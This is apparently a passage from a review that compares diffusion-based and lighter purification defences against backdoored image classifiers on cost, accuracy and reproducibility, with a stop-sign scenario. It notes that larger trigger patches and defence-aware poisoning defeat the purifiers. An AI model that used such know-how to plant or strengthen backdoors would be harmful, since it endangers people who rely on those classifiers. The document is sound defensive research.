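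BDMAE's speed ranking varies just as much between papers. Shi and colleagues found ZIP three times faster than BDMAE, Yang and colleagues found ZIP with DDIM only 1.3 times faster, and Yu and colleagues found BDMAE five times faster than ZIP. A published time is therefore useful only if it is reported with the sampler, number of steps, image size and hardware.

SemPurify is twice as fast as ZIP in these tests but uses 3.7 times as much memory. Yu and colleagues attribute the memory use to the large text-to-image model. SemPurify may be faster partly because it works on a compressed version of the picture, so each pass takes less computation. An A100 has enough memory for it, but it would take up most of the 8 GB on the RTX 3070 that Shi and colleagues used for their timings.

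### Purifying 64 photos at once

Shi and colleagues propose two further savings for ZIP. The first is to combine small photos into one large image and purify them together. If the diffusion model accepts images of $L \times L$ pixels and each photo measures $l \times l$, then $(L/l)^2$ photos fit. A 256×256 model can thus purify 64 CIFAR-10 photos in one run, and ZIP then cuts the result back into separate photos.

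On CIFAR-10, purifying images in batches of 64 was 33 times faster than purifying them one at a time, about half the ideal gain of 64. Shi and colleagues also report that purification can take less time than classification, but they batched images only for purification. The comparison is unfair because the classifier could also process images in batches.

Tiling requires 64 photos at once. That is easy for an archive, but a car with one camera would have to wait for 63 more photos before purifying the first photo of a sign. Tiling also doesn't help when the photos are already as large as the model's input. Shi and colleagues suggest shrinking larger photos to fit, which would discard detail before purification.

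The tiled photos may also affect one another. Pooling keeps them separate as long as the kernel size divides 32, but the denoiser uses the area around each pixel, and near a border that area includes part of the next photo. A mosaic of unrelated thumbnails also differs from the ordinary photos the model was trained on. Shi and colleagues report the gain in speed but no separate accuracy figure for tiled photos, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

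### Purifying only the flagged photos

The second saving is for photos that arrive one at a time. A fast detector checks each photo first, and ZIP purifies only those it flags. If the detector takes $c_d$ seconds, purification takes $c_p$ seconds, and the detector flags a share $f$ of the photos, the average cost is

$$c = c_d + f\,c_p$$

Shi and colleagues report a 39-fold gain using a detector called SCALE-UP on a set of photos of which 5% were poisoned. Yet if the detector flagged every poisoned photo, $f$ would be at least 0.05, and the gain could not exceed 20 even if detection took no time. Either the detector missed about half of the poisoned photos or the comparison included some other saving, but the published description of the experiment does not show which.

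The detector's mistakes matter more than its speed. If it misses 10% of triggered photos, those photos reach the classifier unpurified, and nearly all of the attacks succeed. If the remaining photos have ZIP's average ASR on CIFAR-10, 5.87%, the overall ASR would be about 15%. False alarms raise $f$, and therefore the average computation per image, but they don't weaken the defence.

SCALE-UP also relies on the classifier's predictions, so the combined defence is no longer query-free. It reduces only the average time per image. A flagged photo of a stop sign still takes the full purification time, and an attacker can raise the average again by sending many triggered photos.

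### Doing without diffusion: Lite-BD

*Lite-BD*, published in February 2026, avoids the repeated passes by leaving out the diffusion model. Its first stage shrinks the photo by a random factor and enlarges it again with a pretrained super-resolution network, which takes one pass. The paper tests two such networks, Real-ESRGAN and SwinIR. If the classifier labels the new photo differently from the original, Lite-BD takes this as a sign that it has broken a trigger and keeps the new photo.

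If the label stays the same, the second stage splits the photo into frequency bands, from broad shapes to fine detail. It removes one band at a time and queries the classifier after each removal. Among the versions that change the label, it keeps the one missing the highest band, since fine detail matters least to the content. It then sharpens that version's edges.

On CIFAR-10, the Real-ESRGAN version took an average of 0.05 seconds per image, compared with 1.70 for ZIP and 6.17 for SampDetox. The paper reports these as 34-fold and 123-fold speed-ups but does not name the hardware.

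Two of the ten attacks, BPP and LIRA, inflate these ratios. ZIP took about one second per photo for the other eight, but 2.42 seconds for BPP and 6.38 for LIRA, which learns its trigger. SampDetox also took longer on these two attacks. A query-free purifier runs the same number of steps whatever the trigger, so something other than the trigger must have slowed those runs. Excluding both attacks, Lite-BD is about 22 times faster than ZIP and 106 times faster than SampDetox.

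Even the lower figure for SampDetox was probably measured without DDIM. Yang and colleagues measured 0.0651 seconds with DDIM, including classification, and that is close to Lite-BD's average. The hardware may differ, so these times do not establish which method is faster.

Lite-BD's average may also underestimate the time it needs in ordinary use. It took 0.02 seconds for BadNets, where the first stage is usually enough, but 0.11 for SIG and 0.12 for LF, which usually need the second. A clean photo whose label never changes has to go through both stages and every query. If the reported times come from triggered photos, as this pattern suggests, a service that receives mostly clean photos would need closer to 0.12 seconds for each.

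The next table compares accuracy, averaged over ten attacks. The averages are recalculated from the results for each attack because some of the printed averages don't match those results.

| Benchmark | Defence | CA | PA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ZIP | 87.9% | 51.2% | 40.4% |
| | SampDetox | 77.9% | 52.8% | 29.4% |
| | Lite-BD, Real-ESRGAN | 88.2% | 82.0% | 7.2% |
| | Lite-BD, SwinIR | 86.3% | 73.6% | 8.3% |
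| GTSRB | ZIP | 92.9% | 70.3% | 38.0% |
| | SampDetox | 87.5% | 78.2% | 24.2% |
| | Lite-BD, Real-ESRGAN | 82.6% | 68.9% | 20.0% |
| | Lite-BD, SwinIR | 89.6% | 62.3% | 27.7% |

On CIFAR-10, Lite-BD with Real-ESRGAN is best on all three measures. One of the attacks is a 6×6 BadNets patch, which has four times the area of the usual 3×3 patch and almost completely defeats both diffusion methods.

Lite-BD compares less well on traffic signs. SampDetox recovers the true label more often, and against the BadNets patch, the attack in the carmaker's case, Lite-BD with Real-ESRGAN leaves an attack success rate of 54.4%, compared with 24.2% for SampDetox. According to the paper, the diffusion models for ZIP and SampDetox were trained on the benchmarks themselves, while Lite-BD's networks were not. This may explain part of SampDetox's lead.

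Lite-BD can also mislabel clean photos, because it relies on the assumption that a label change after shrinking is evidence of a trigger. If shrinking a clean sign blurs a digit and changes the label, Lite-BD keeps the wrong label. On Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the Real-ESRGAN version has a CA of 73.4%, compared with 86.7% for ZIP.

### A service with 100 photos a second

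Suppose a company has to purify 100 photos every second and each graphics card handles one photo at a time. The number of cards it needs is 100 times the seconds per photo, rounded up. The table shows this number for each method, using timings from Yang and colleagues for small photos and from Yu and colleagues for larger ones. The numbers for larger photos are based on the assumption, argued above, that Yu and colleagues ran ZIP with DDIM and SampDetox without it.

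| Defence | Cards for 32×32 photos (RTX 4090) | Cards for 256×256 photos (A100) |
|---|---|---|
| None, classification only | 5 | – |
| SampDetox with DDIM | 7 | – |
| ZIP with DDIM | 36 | 105 |
| BDMAE | 48 | 21 |
| SampDetox | 50 | 1,222 |
| ZIP | 1,392 | – |
| SemPurify | – | 52 |
| DataElixir | – | 1,530 |

Lite-BD would need 5 cards at its reported CIFAR-10 average, or 12 if most photos go through both stages. Processing photos in batches would reduce all these numbers, but the size of the reduction can't be calculated from the published timings. If a detector flagged 5% of the larger photos and only those were purified, ZIP would need 6 cards instead of 105, plus any the detector needs.

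More GPUs let the service handle more photos, but they don't purify any single photo faster. SampDetox took 12.2 seconds per photo on the A100. A car at 50 km/h travels about 170 metres in that time, so it would pass the stop sign long before the classifier received the purified photo. SemPurify took 0.51 seconds, in which the car would travel 7 metres.

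## Whether the results hold when other groups run the defences

Published running times for the same purifier differ mainly because groups used different samplers and hardware. Accuracy figures also vary between papers, and those differences are harder to explain. They matter to the carmaker, which needs to know what accuracy to expect from its own copy of a defence.

The table compares CIFAR-10 results for ZIP and SampDetox from the papers that introduced them and from later papers that ran them as baselines. All values are percentages, and "CA before" is the clean accuracy of the backdoored classifier without a purifier.

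| Defence and attack | Run by | Classifier | Trigger | CA before | CA | PA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP, BadNets | Shi and colleagues | ResNet-34 | random 2×2 patch | 82.31 | 78.97 | 79.10 | 5.53 |
| | Yang and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | 3×3 checkerboard | 92.00 | 88.12 | 86.52 | 7.17 |
| | Yu and colleagues | ResNet-34 | random 2×2 patch | 88.41 | 82.55 | 82.13 | 0.90 |
| | *Lite-BD* | ResNet-18 | 6×6 patch | 95.0 | 88.6 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
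| ZIP, Blended | Shi and colleagues | ResNet-34 | random pattern, rate 0.2 | 80.26 | 72.62 | 57.98 | 7.75 |
| | Yang and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | cartoon | 93.85 | 88.51 | 63.81 | 8.72 |
| | Yu and colleagues | ResNet-34 | random pattern, rate 0.2 | 87.96 | 72.65 | 58.14 | 1.60 |
| | *Lite-BD* | ResNet-18 | blended pattern | 94.6 | 88.1 | 72.4 | 6.4 |
| SampDetox, BadNets | Yang and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | 3×3 checkerboard | 92.00 | 89.57 | 90.15 | 2.11 |
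| | Yu and colleagues | ResNet-34 | random 2×2 patch | 88.41 | 77.54 | 76.11 | 1.04 |
| | *Lite-BD* | ResNet-18 | 6×6 patch | 95.0 | 76.3 | 3.4 | 98.8 |
| SampDetox, Blended | Yang and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | cartoon | 93.85 | 90.23 | 86.65 | 1.96 |
| | Yu and colleagues | ResNet-34 | random pattern, rate 0.2 | 87.96 | 77.19 | 69.17 | 0.72 |
| | *Lite-BD* | ResNet-18 | blended pattern | 94.6 | 77.2 | 64.8 | 6.3 |

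ZIP's results against small patches hold. With patches of 2×2 or 3×3 pixels, three groups found an attack success rate (ASR) between 0.90% and 7.17%, and clean accuracy fell by three to six points. ZIP's weakness against Blended is also consistent. In all four experiments, ASR stays below 9%, but between 28% and 42% of the triggered photos still get a wrong label.

SampDetox also removes small patches and blended patterns whoever runs it. In these rows, however, accuracy on clean photos falls by 2 to 4 points in its own paper and by 11 to 19 points in the other two.

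### The larger patch

Both defences failed almost completely against the 6×6 patch in *Lite-BD*, but this doesn't contradict the other results, because that patch is much larger than the triggers in those tests. *Lite-BD* suggests that the diffusion models may reconstruct a trigger of this size.

The same experiments gave a similar result for a second attack, Label Consistent. Its ASR was 100.0% after ZIP and 93.8% after SampDetox, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 2.06% and 1.55% with the 3×3 checkerboard. A larger patch could explain the difference here too, if Label Consistent used the same patch as BadNets.

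On a 32×32 photo, the defences therefore seem to stop working once the patch covers somewhere between 9 and 36 pixels. A small patch helps an attacker who wants to avoid notice, but someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign can easily choose a bigger one. The good results against small patches are weak evidence that the defences would stop that attacker.

### Differences with ordinary causes

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the classifiers. Three groups trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 without a backdoor, and its accuracy was 80.15% for Shi and colleagues, 85.34% for Yang and colleagues and 88.48% for Yu and colleagues. A purifier cannot be expected to reach 88% with a classifier that starts at 80%, so it is better to compare the loss in clean accuracy than the final accuracy.

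Comparing the loss in accuracy can also reveal disagreements that the final figures don't show. ZIP's CA against Blended is 72.62% in its own paper and 72.65% in the rerun by Yu's group, and the PA figures almost match as well. But the rerun's classifier was 7.7 points more accurate before ZIP was applied, so ZIP lowered its CA by 15.3 points, twice the loss in the original experiment.

The same attack name can cover different triggers. The Blended trigger is a random pattern in some papers, a cartoon in others, and possibly a translucent patch in the TRIM experiments. Shi's and Yu's groups built their attacks with the BackdoorBox toolkit, while Yang's group followed the settings of another toolkit, BackdoorBench.

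Comparing averages can also mislead when papers test different attacks. On GTSRB, ZIP's average CA is 95.79% in its own paper and 81.30% in the rerun by Yu and colleagues. Both averages cover BadNets, Blended and PhysicalBA, but the rerun also includes Semantic Blended and WaNet, on which ZIP did badly. On the three shared attacks, ZIP averages 86.26% in the rerun, which reduces the gap from 14.5 points to a still large 9.5.

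### Why SampDetox costs more in the reruns

The choice of classifier explains part of SampDetox's gap. Yang and colleagues also ran SampDetox on ResNet-34, where its CA under BadNets was 84.27%. Yu and colleagues got 77.54% with the same architecture in their rerun, so the gap is about 7 points instead of 12. Yet Yu and colleagues' classifier was probably more accurate before purification, which should have raised their CA.

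Random sampling cannot explain a gap of this size. When Yang and colleagues repeated their ten CIFAR-10 tests with the faster DDIM sampler, no CA, PA or ASR figure changed by more than 0.21 points. The comparison also shows that they used DDPM for their main results and that DDIM was just as accurate on this benchmark.

The two reruns of SampDetox agree surprisingly well. Its average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 78.1% in the rerun by Yu's group and 77.9% in *Lite-BD*, although the classifiers averaged 89.4% and 93.3% without a defence. SampDetox's own paper reports an average of 88.6%. An unsuitable diffusion model could have caused the loss in the first rerun, but the second used a model trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

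The settings or the code are therefore the more likely cause. For example, the second stage's formula appears to be misprinted, and implementing it as printed would damage clean photos. Yang and colleagues have released their code, so someone could test this explanation by running it unchanged on the other groups' classifiers. Until someone does, the carmaker should expect a loss closer to that in the reruns.

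### ZIP on traffic signs

ZIP's results on GTSRB are less consistent. Each "after" cell gives CA, PA and ASR in per cent.

| Run by | Classifier | BadNets: CA before | BadNets: after ZIP | Blended: CA before | Blended: after ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 96.53 | 96.18 / 96.03 / 6.19 | 96.58 | 95.74 / 81.27 / 8.53 |
| Yang and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | 95.18 | 92.58 / 85.78 / 6.44 | 98.21 | 91.85 / 64.46 / 8.99 |
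| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 98.31 | 89.85 / 88.34 / 3.63 | 98.17 | 78.85 / 66.56 / 3.42 |
| *Lite-BD* | VGG-11 | 94.7 | 94.2 / 60.4 / 50.6 | 95.2 | 94.7 / 36.0 / 77.4 |

The last two groups got opposite results. In the rerun by Yu and colleagues, ZIP stopped nearly all the attacks but damaged many clean signs. In *Lite-BD*, ZIP left clean signs almost untouched but let through half of the BadNets attacks and most of the Blended ones. The two groups may have run ZIP at different settings, since a stronger blur would stop more attacks and damage more clean signs.

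Yu's group may also have changed ZIP's settings from one attack to the next, as Shi and colleagues did. Four of the group's CIFAR-10 classifiers had almost the same accuracy before purification, between 87.96% and 88.47%. After SampDetox, they were still within one percentage point of each other. After ZIP, they ranged from 58.77% for WaNet to 82.55% for BadNets. ZIP does not use the classifier, so a fixed setting would give all four classifiers practically the same purified photos.

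Another possible explanation for the WaNet figure is that warping a photo also softens it slightly, so the classifier trained on warped photos responded to ZIP's blur as if it were the trigger. If so, the problem was specific to that classifier, because the WaNet classifiers in the other two reruns kept a CA of about 87% to 88% after ZIP.

ShrinkPad is a useful check because it involves no diffusion model. Under BadNets on GTSRB, its CA was 78.33% for Shi's group, 41.84% for Yu's group and 9.1% in *Lite-BD*. If the amount of padding was the same, Yu's group had traffic-sign classifiers that were unusually sensitive to any change in the image. That would help explain why both ZIP and SampDetox reduced accuracy so much there. Sensitivity doesn't fully explain it, though, since the VGG-11 classifier that failed under ShrinkPad lost only half a point under ZIP.

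The undefended figures need checking too. The BadNets classifier that Yang and colleagues trained on GTSRB gave the target label to only 62.31% of patched signs and the true label to 3.16%. More than a third therefore got some other wrong label, which is strange for a classifier with a CA of 95.18%. SampDetox's good result on this attack, the closest match to the carmaker's case, was measured against a backdoor that didn't work properly.

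### When neither method is the group's own

Researchers have more reason to get the best out of their own method than out of its rivals. Yang and colleagues chose SampDetox's noise levels after seeing results for the attacks in their main evaluation, but ran BDMAE and Sancdifi with the settings from the original papers. Yu and colleagues used DataElixir only at inference, although it was designed to clean training sets.

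Yang and colleagues set ZIP's hyperparameter, presumably $\lambda$, to 2 for all ten attacks, whereas Shi and colleagues used 10 for patches. Against the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, ZIP still lost only 3.9 points of clean accuracy, compared with 3.3 in the original paper. A single value may therefore be good enough, although the new runs also used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, which could have reduced the loss.

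Two papers compare ZIP with SampDetox but introduced neither defence. The researchers wanted a third method to beat both, but had no obvious reason to favour one of the two over the other. Each table cell gives average CA, PA and ASR in per cent, and the averages for *Lite-BD* are recalculated from its individual results.

| Run by | Benchmark | ZIP | SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 75.7 / 71.7 / 2.7 | 78.1 / 74.5 / 0.9 |
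| | GTSRB | 81.3 / 75.3 / 6.8 | 51.9 / 47.0 / 5.3 |
| | Imagenette | 81.3 / 78.8 / 6.6 | 85.7 / 59.1 / 29.4 |
| *Lite-BD* | CIFAR-10 | 87.9 / 51.2 / 40.4 | 77.9 / 52.8 / 29.4 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 86.7 / 56.8 / 35.9 | 78.1 / 67.3 / 23.3 |
| | GTSRB | 92.9 / 70.3 / 38.0 | 87.5 / 78.2 / 24.2 |

SampDetox lets through fewer attacks in five of the six comparisons, and ZIP preserves clean accuracy better in four. On CIFAR-10, SampDetox led ZIP by 7.4 points of PA in its own paper, but by only 2.7 and 1.6 points in the two reruns. On traffic signs, the two groups disagree about which method is better, so the carmaker could not use these figures to choose between the methods.

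The traffic-sign figures in *Lite-BD* are also inconsistent. Against Blended, ZIP's PA and ASR add up to 113.4%. If both were measured on the same photos, at least 13.4% of those photos would have to belong to the target class, compared with about 5.7% in the tests by Shi and colleagues. The two percentages may come from different sets of photos, in which case the methods can't be ranked fairly by the ASR column.

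Most of these papers rank their own method first. *Lite-BD* is a partial exception, since its own table shows SampDetox with a higher PA on traffic signs. Wording can also make a lead look bigger. Yu and colleagues report that SemPurify improves PA by 19.8% over the next-best method against Blended on CIFAR-10, but this is a relative increase, from 69.17% to 82.84%, or 13.7 points.

### Models other than small classifiers

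Yu and colleagues also ran the older purifiers on CLIP and got better results. On Caltech101, the BadCLIP attack succeeded on only 1.10% of triggered photos after ZIP and 0.33% after SampDetox. On OxfordPets, the ASR was 5.70% after ZIP and 4.08% after SampDetox, with PA above 90% for both. Clean accuracy there fell from 96.00% to about 90%, perhaps because telling cat and dog breeds apart depends on fine detail. Weak noise usually breaks faint perturbations like BadCLIP's, so these results don't extend to patches.

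Neither method did as well on EDSR, the super-resolution model. The SSIM between its output and the attacker's picture was still 0.38 after ZIP and 0.27 after SampDetox, and in the published examples the picture was visible after both. In the *BadToken* experiments, ZIP gave a multimodal language model only partial protection.

### What the evaluations leave out

The benchmarks are mostly small. Even Imagenette, which has larger photos, has only ten classes, and they are easy to tell apart. On Tiny-ImageNet, which is harder and has 200 classes, Yang and colleagues found an average PA of 48.3% for SampDetox and 38.1% for ZIP. The undefended classifiers averaged only 56.2% on clean photos. A purifier that blurs away small differences would probably do more harm when there are many similar classes.

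The main experiments also give every triggered photo the same target label. Other backdoors work only on certain classes, as in the original attack on stop signs, or shift each class to a different label. ZIP and SampDetox would purify the photos in the same way, but the classifier might respond differently to what remains of the trigger. Defences that look for one suspicious label, such as DataElixir, are more likely to perform worse on these backdoors.

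Few of the attackers in these tests know about the defence. Shi and colleagues tested one who does. Their attacker put triggers on 5% of the training photos, purified those photos with ZIP, gave them the target label and trained the classifier on the result. The classifier learned to recognise whatever ZIP leaves behind, so the defence itself set off the backdoor. The attack therefore worked far more often with ZIP than with no purifier.

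An attacker could run a public purifier on thousands of candidate triggers and keep the one that survives best. None of the experiments described here includes such a search.

Repeated runs are also rare, and Yang and colleagues report no error bars. If a test uses 10,000 photos, an ASR near 2% has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points from chance alone, so Sancdifi's 1.92% against BadNets and SampDetox's 2.11% are practically tied. This calculation leaves out the larger uncertainty from training, since two classifiers trained on the same poisoned data can learn the trigger differently.

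### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would start with a shared set of backdoored classifiers, published with their undefended CA, PA and ASR. Each purifier would use one setting for all attacks. Its developers could tune that setting on a few known attacks, but the final test would use different ones. The triggers should include patches of several sizes, because a change from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels seems to matter more than the choice between ZIP and SampDetox.

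For query-free methods, testers can enforce the single setting by purifying the clean photos once, before choosing a classifier, and giving the same files to every classifier. Publishing those files would let other groups check the clean accuracy without running the purifier, and would expose any setting that changed with the attack. Purifying once would also save computing time, since a test with ten attacks would need one purified clean set instead of ten.

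Each purifier should also run twice, once with a diffusion model trained on the benchmark and once with a general one, because a defender may have only the general model. Methods built around a particular model, such as SemPurify, could keep it if the results state the model's training data.

The tester should report CA, PA and ASR together and leave photos of the target class out of the ASR. Training several classifiers per attack, each from a different random start, would show how much the results vary. Before comparing the methods, the tester should also reproduce each one's published result on its original benchmark. If SampDetox still lost 11 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 3 in its original paper, the tester should look for a mistake before ranking it.
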